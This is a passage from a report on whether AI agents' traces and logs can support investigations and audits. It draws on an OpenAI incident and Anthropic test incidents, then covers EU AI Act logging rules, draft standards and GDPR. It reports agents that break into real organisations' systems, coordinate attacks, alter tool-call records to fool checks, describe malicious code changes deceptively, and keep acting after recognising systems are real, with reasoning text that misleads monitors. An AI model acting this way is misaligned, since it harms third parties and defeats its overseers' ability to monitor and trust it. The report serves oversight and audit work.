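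OpenAI's report, which draws on some of the same records, still describes the agents mainly as looking for the solutions, but its figures support the point about impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI could calculate the 93% only because its records linked messages to tasks.

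The choice of records affected what the researchers could learn. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which they had already seen. They then learned that a recurring name, which they had thought was a phase of a project, belonged to an agent that had assigned work to many of the others.

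### Scope and redactions

OpenAI set the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the researchers. The questions covered the agents' reasoning, cooperation and concealment, but not OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The account of who saw the warnings of May and June, and what they decided, therefore rests on OpenAI's word. Fortune (2026) also noted the limited period the outside researchers could examine.

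OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 passages of original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 publicly, and they had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some quantities and details of how it trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

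The investigators also say that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their choices in drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but readers can't compare most of the report with the transcripts.

The researchers also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant they couldn't replay a run with one message removed to see whether the agent would still have joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

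### Gaps and false entries in the transcripts

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times. A commercial tracing product would probably have recorded the missing times, because it times every span.

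Most transcripts also lacked some activity. An agent's recent history disappeared when the computer it was using reset, and some transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. To estimate the loss, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that posted them. They concluded that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. A deployer could run the same kind of test by picking emails from its mail server and checking whether each appears in a trace.

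The researchers could not establish why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that some outside process ended the agents.

Agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran, because they wanted to fool a check they imagined. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained altered tool calls. All the alterations the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would be harder to detect.

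OpenAI's report states that no observed attempt to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two reports conflict unless those graders and monitors use a different copy of the logs from the one the researchers received.

A hash chain would not have exposed the false output, because it only reveals changes made after a record is saved, and the output was already false by then. Detecting this earlier change requires a second record from a machine that the agent can't control. Hugging Face's platform logs provided one for actions that reached its systems, but not for commands that ran inside OpenAI's test environment.

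### AI models as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could have read only a small fraction of them in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the records and write up its findings, which filled well over a thousand pages. OpenAI first had to lift the safeguards that blocked some of this work.

The model made errors that the researchers missed for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

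GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they didn't notice it lying. Investigators who can should use a model from another family, or give both models the same samples of the records and look into any disagreement. However, the researchers say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI help.

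### Stored transcripts that nobody had read

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own past security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 stored runs. By 24 July, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. These cases also come from a laboratory, but each run involved a single agent, which makes them closer to an ordinary deployment.

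In one incident, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude couldn't reach the invented company, it broke into the real one. It did so in four runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, Claude eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop. A business agent could also confuse two suppliers with similar names, and a trace without tool arguments would not show the mistake.

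The prompts in these transcripts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left the connection open. A trace records an agent's instructions but not whether they were accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that it and the partner that built the tests could have studied the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped.

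By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and they had not noticed the intrusion either. Without the stored transcripts, it might never have been discovered.

The transcripts were still available after about three months because Anthropic generally keeps transcripts for benchmark tests. LangSmith's base retention period and the normal retention periods of Datadog and Claude Code would all have ended by then.

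The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked the set containing this incident, which came from runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. By then the January run was more than 180 days old, which exceeds the longest retention period LangSmith's hosted service now allows.

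Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to an assessment it published in September (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also reported the scale). A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then read. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A deployer could search its traces in the same two stages, but only if it had stored the text in which web addresses appear.

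### An explanation that changed

The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's view of why the incidents happened. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures than to model faults, because Claude had often written that it believed it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said this account had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its own beliefs.

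In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model that saw the same tool results without the preceding conversation were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded from these replays that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on.

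Anthropic ran its newer monitors of reasoning text on the incidents, and they missed this one because the same written reasoning from Claude misled them into treating everything as simulated. Investigators and monitors would do better to treat reasoning text as a claim to be checked than as proof of motive.

Anthropic has also given METR more latitude than OpenAI did. Its agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident dates, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information.

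### The same records in a commercial deployment

A deployer that buys a hosted model would start an investigation with less evidence than either laboratory had, because the provider controls the reasoning text, the model's internal signals and access to old versions. An outsider would have even less, as the EchoLeak case showed.

A deployer would usually have the advantage of far fewer traces to search, and most tracing products would give it exact times and a way to link a run to its task. The table assumes that the deployer had connected every agent to such a product and switched on content capture.

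| Case | Records investigators used | Who held them | Would a commercial tracing product have held the same? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Logs from the outside sandbox | The sandbox, until Hugging Face retrieved some of them | In part, as the commands each agent sent and the replies it received |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Logs of the platform the agents entered | Hugging Face | No, because they belong to the target |
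| Hugging Face intrusion | Security alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | OpenAI | Not in a specialist tracing tool, though a general monitoring suite might raise similar ones |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents' transcripts | OpenAI, which showed about 1,300 to outside researchers | Mostly, and with exact times, but reasoning text only if the model provider returned it |
| Hugging Face intrusion | The agents' message board | OpenAI | Only in pieces, in the traces of agents that read or wrote messages |
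| Hugging Face intrusion | Stolen credentials found by both companies | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Possibly the deployer's half, but the match needed both companies |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Stored test transcripts | Anthropic | Yes, apart from any reasoning text the provider withheld, but many products would have deleted them by the time of the search |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Network logs of the test environment, which could have revealed the open connection sooner | Anthropic and its partner | No, unless the deployer also sent its network records to the product |
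| Anthropic's first three incidents | Replays and readings of the models' internal signals | Anthropic | No, because both require access to the model itself |

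## Whether traces can support an audit

An auditor often starts with a rule, whereas the people who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion knew what had gone wrong before they opened a transcript. Suppose the company that deployed the office assistant requires a manager's approval before any customer file leaves the company, and a large customer asks an outside auditor to confirm that the assistant followed this policy all year. That year's records contain the leak, but nobody has reported it.

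### What an auditor needs from a record

An auditor first needs to know which agents the record should cover, over which dates, and for what work. A trace store holds only the data it has received. If a developer never connected an agent to the store, nothing in it shows that the agent exists. The auditor therefore needs a list of agents from another source, such as the accounts and access keys the company has issued to them.

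Missing traces quickly weaken an audit. Suppose an AI assistant handled 50,000 requests in a year, but only 45,000 have stored traces. The auditor reads a random 300 of these and finds no policy breaches. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the stored traces contain a breach, so up to about 450 could. All 5,000 requests without traces could also be breaches, which raises the upper limit for the year to about 5,450, or 11%. Reading more stored traces could lower the estimate of 450, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the other 5,000 requests.

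Missing traces matter less if they were dropped at random, as in head sampling. Head sampling would probably miss any single leak, but it gives an auditor a fair sample of the year, provided the deployer can prove that nobody changed the setting or deleted traces afterwards. Retention rules cause more trouble because the traces they leave may not be a fair sample. If a product deletes traces after 30 days except those an engineer has opened, an audit in January would find December's traces and only a few older ones that engineers had chosen to read.

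An audit also needs a complete and unaltered record. Hash chains and locked storage protect only records that have already been stored, and few tracing products offer either. To find omissions, the auditor could sample the agent's sent emails on the mail server and look for them in the traces. Looking up emails from the traces on the mail server would show whether the agent actually sent them.

An auditor must also be able to link each action to a responsible person and to the permission it relied on. OpenTelemetry's conventions have no field for the user, the account or the approval, but a deployer can add them. Even then, a trace might show that a manager approved an email without showing that the manager had the authority to release customer files. To check that, the auditor would need the policy and the list of approvers in force that day. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that detailed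 logs aren't always sufficient evidence, and that conclusions drawn from them must be tested against a criterion.

Lastly, the auditor must be able to choose what to read. Deployers control their own trace stores, and an auditor who receives an exported file can't tell what was left out. The outside researchers at OpenAI had this problem with their first set of transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) predicts a similar bias when companies give governments information voluntarily, because the companies with the most goodwill may provide the most. It adds that industry-funded monitoring can be poor if the incentives are wrong. The same could be true of an auditor the deployer hires and can replace.

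A typical trace store meets none of these needs by itself. Access is the easiest to provide, since the deployer can give the auditor a read-only account for the whole store. Meeting the other needs requires records from outside the tracing product.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only from "high-risk" systems, which are mainly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or built into regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that handles email would usually not count as high-risk, but it probably would if it also ranked job applicants.

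The Act gives different duties to the provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. The provider may not be the company that runs the underlying model.

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its life | Provider | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
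| 19 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Provider | The same dates |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Deployer | The same dates |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 set the logging dates. Its text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the recitals in the official version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

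If a company puts a high-risk agent on the market before the relevant date, the logging duties apply only once the agent's design changes significantly. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without being subject to them. Companies often replace an agent's underlying model, so it could matter a great deal whether a new model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

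The EU AI Act specifies the purposes of logs in more detail than their contents. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German technical association, lists three purposes: detecting risks and major modifications, letting the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its use. The Act sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each session, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

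An auditor would like a similar list for agents, particularly the names of the people responsible. But Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. They also warn that six months may be too short to notice an attack planted in small steps. It's also too short for a yearly audit, because by 31 December a deployer that kept only the minimum would have deleted everything from before July.

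A deployer that turns an ordinary assistant into a high-risk system, for example by using the office assistant to rank job applicants, can also take on the provider's duties. The assistant's original maker normally has to help with documents, known faults and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Without that help, the deployer would still have to meet the logging duty for software whose inner workings it might not be able to see.

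### When an incident must be reported

The duty to report serious incidents already formally applies. But the EU has postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so it isn't clear how many companies have to report anything before December 2027.

Pustozerova and colleagues note that providers have a duty to report a successful attack on an agent only if it causes harm. If the company's mail server had blocked the customer's file, the provider would have had nothing to report under this article, even though the supplier's email had taken control of the assistant. Reports of such near misses would be valuable to other companies that use the same product.

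They suggest EU aviation law as a model. It combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and avoids punishing the person who reports. Companies worried about exposing trade secrets may otherwise report too little.

Incidents go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks also report to the AI Office under a separate code of practice. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, this code reflects the fact that a company can't rely on reconstructing an incident afterwards and has to decide in advance what to record.

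### Unfinished logging standards

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that the AI Act leaves out. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards on record keeping, among other subjects. Once the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

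Two logging standards are being developed. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had just reached its final draft and that its European counterpart had gone out for comment. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international standard sets out capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model, for use alongside a risk management system.

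According to VDE's summary of a 2025 draft, ISO/IEC 24970 would require systems to log events during routine operation, automated checks and human intervention. Records of human intervention could give auditors the approvals that OpenTelemetry's conventions omit. But much of the required content concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations and retries, and none of the office assistant's eight spans had an error. The draft also sets no fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and still produce records that an auditor couldn't easily compare.

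The European draft is closer to what an auditor needs. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from a system's logs for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, a standard that a hash chain cannot meet.

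CEN's definition of an event also includes an expected change that doesn't happen. A trace records only steps that ran, so a missing approval leaves no span. Under CEN's definition, a system could log "no approval received" as an event, and an auditor could search for it.

The draft would also extend the retention period for hazards that could cause irreversible harm, requiring logs to last until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. That would suit a leaked file better than six months, but it might not cover every leak, because the draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. A leak of a private person's details could qualify, but a leak of another company's prices might not.

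All of this could change before publication. *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (ISS, 2026), a page from Serbia's standards institute, shows a comment period from 28 May to 27 July 2026. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the first logging duties apply. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that a related standard on quality management was published in Britain in July. That standard covers how a provider organises and documents its work, so it can help an auditor judge the company's procedures more than any particular trace.

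The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Naik and colleagues summarise its four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. These help a company organise its work on risk, but they don't specify which fields an auditor should expect in an agent's trace.

Some vendors already use the AI Act to sell their products. Traccia, a product from Naik and colleagues, produces evidence packages and maps them to five of the Act's articles, including all three on logging. Until the standards are finished, such a mapping is the vendor's own reading of the law, so an auditor should still check what the package contains.

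### How data-protection law limits the record

The EU's data-protection law still applies under the amended AI Act, including to the logs that the Act requires. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimisation and forbids companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than their stated purpose needs.

The Act's six-month minimum gives the deployer of a high-risk system a legal reason to keep the logs. The office assistant's deployer would have to find another justification, such as security, and show that it needs the full text of employees' email for that purpose. If it collected the traces for debugging, it couldn't simply reuse them to monitor staff. People can also ask a company to erase their data, although the GDPR makes exceptions for data the company needs to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim.

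The draft logging standards have similar limits. VDE reports that under ISO/IEC 24970, logs would include user identities only where privacy permits, and only logs with a regulatory or legal purpose would be stored long term. Outside recipients, such as auditors, would have to guarantee that they would store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed.

Fortunately, an audit needs less text than an investigation. To check the policy on customer files, the deployer could keep a short entry for each outgoing email for a year or more, and delete the messages themselves much sooner:

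```
Time       2026-03-09 09:14:08
Agent      office-assistant, copy 3
Account    [code for the employee's account]
File       customer file 20817
Recipient  outside the company, [code for the address]
Approval   none
```

This record would still count as personal data, but it would be much easier to justify than a copy of everyone's mail. An auditor could use it to find every customer file the assistant sent without approval. It wouldn't show why the assistant sent them, so the deployer would need some way to save the full trace of any run that broke the rule.

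### Who can order an outside audit

The 2026 amendments let the AI Office inspect the premises of companies it supervises, copy their records, question their staff, demand access to their AI systems and appoint independent auditors. It can also order a company to keep any data needed to check its compliance. Such an order could stop a trace store from deleting old records on schedule, but it wouldn't recover traces already deleted. The AI Office can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If a company refuses to cooperate, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

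Few businesses that use agents are subject to these powers. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office mainly supervises companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, along with AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If Anthropic built an office assistant on its own Claude models, the AI Office could investigate Anthropic, but national authorities would remain responsible for the business whose assistant leaked the file.

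The amended Act may reach tracing vendors indirectly. A company that supplies a tool or service that forms part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information, access and help it will give, and can be fined if it doesn't. A tracing product built into a hiring agent might well be covered, and the agreement could then guarantee exports, deletion records and access for auditors. The duty doesn't apply to tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence.

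In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted outside reviews of their own records. These reviews may reveal faults in models that deployers also use, but they don't test whether any deployer's traces are complete or whether its staff gave the right approvals.

Stein and colleagues explain why no single company could supply all the evidence. The company that hosts a model receives data about how the model is used, but its customers often expect it to keep that data private. The company that builds an application on the model sees how people use the application. Evidence of the effects may come only from incident reports or surveys of the people affected. An auditor therefore needs permission from several companies, or a law that requires them to provide the evidence.

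### How many organisations could pass

It is easier to ask companies how they govern their AI agents than how good their records are. Deloitte's 2026 survey found that 21% of companies had mature governance, but this figure does not measure the quality of their records. Deloitte also sells advice on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The companies in the survey described themselves and could each decide what "mature" meant, so the 21% doesn't measure how many trace or audit their agents. A company with a detailed policy might have said yes without keeping any traces, and one that stored every trace might have said no because it had no policy. The 74% of companies that expected to use agents within two years include some that hadn't yet started, so the 53-point difference between the figures isn't the share of companies running agents without proper control.

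A better survey would ask what share of a company's agents send traces, whether those traces include tool arguments, how long the company keeps them, and whether anyone outside the company has checked them. Stein and colleagues point out that Britain's statistics office can legally require businesses to answer its surveys. Using that power would avoid relying on the companies most willing to talk about their records.

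### Auditing the office assistant

Suppose the deployer had switched on content capture and kept the trace of the leak until the audit. The trace would settle some of the auditor's questions and leave others to different records:

| Audit question | What the trace shows | Record that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the assistant send a customer's file outside the company? | The file, the address and a reply saying the mail system had accepted the message | Mail server's log, to confirm that the message left |
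| Had the employee asked for this? | No, the request was only to handle the morning's email | The trace is enough, unless the employee gave standing instructions elsewhere |
| Who made the request? | Nothing reliable | Login system's records |
| Whose access did the assistant use? | Nothing reliable | Access logs of the document store and mail server |
| Did an authorised manager approve the email? | No approval, and no pause in which to give one | Approval system, and the list of managers who could approve |
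| Which model decided to send the file? | A name written by the deployer's own software | Model provider's records of the request |
| Did the assistant break the policy on other days? | Nothing about other runs | Logs of outgoing mail and opened files for the whole year |
| Does the trace store contain every run? | Nothing | Model provider's usage records |

The auditor would do better to start with the mail server's log than with the traces. That log should list every message with an attachment sent to an outside address during the year, and the document store's log should show which customer files someone opened shortly before each was sent. The auditor could then check those messages against the approval system and read the traces of any without approval. This would probably find the leak, even though the trace contains no error and the employee noticed nothing.

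The traces would still be necessary if the assistant used employees' own accounts. Even then, if a message had no trace, an employee might have written it, or the assistant might have sent it without leaving a record. A separate account for the assistant would remove this doubt, and a deployer can set one up without changing its tracing product.

An auditor who doubts the deployer's honesty needs to know who runs each of these systems. If an outside company hosts the email, the auditor could ask to receive the logs directly from that company. If the deployer runs its own mail server, document store and approval system, its staff could have altered the records in all three. The model provider's usage records would then be the main independent check. They could show that the assistant had run more often than the traces suggest, but not necessarily where it had sent the customer's file.
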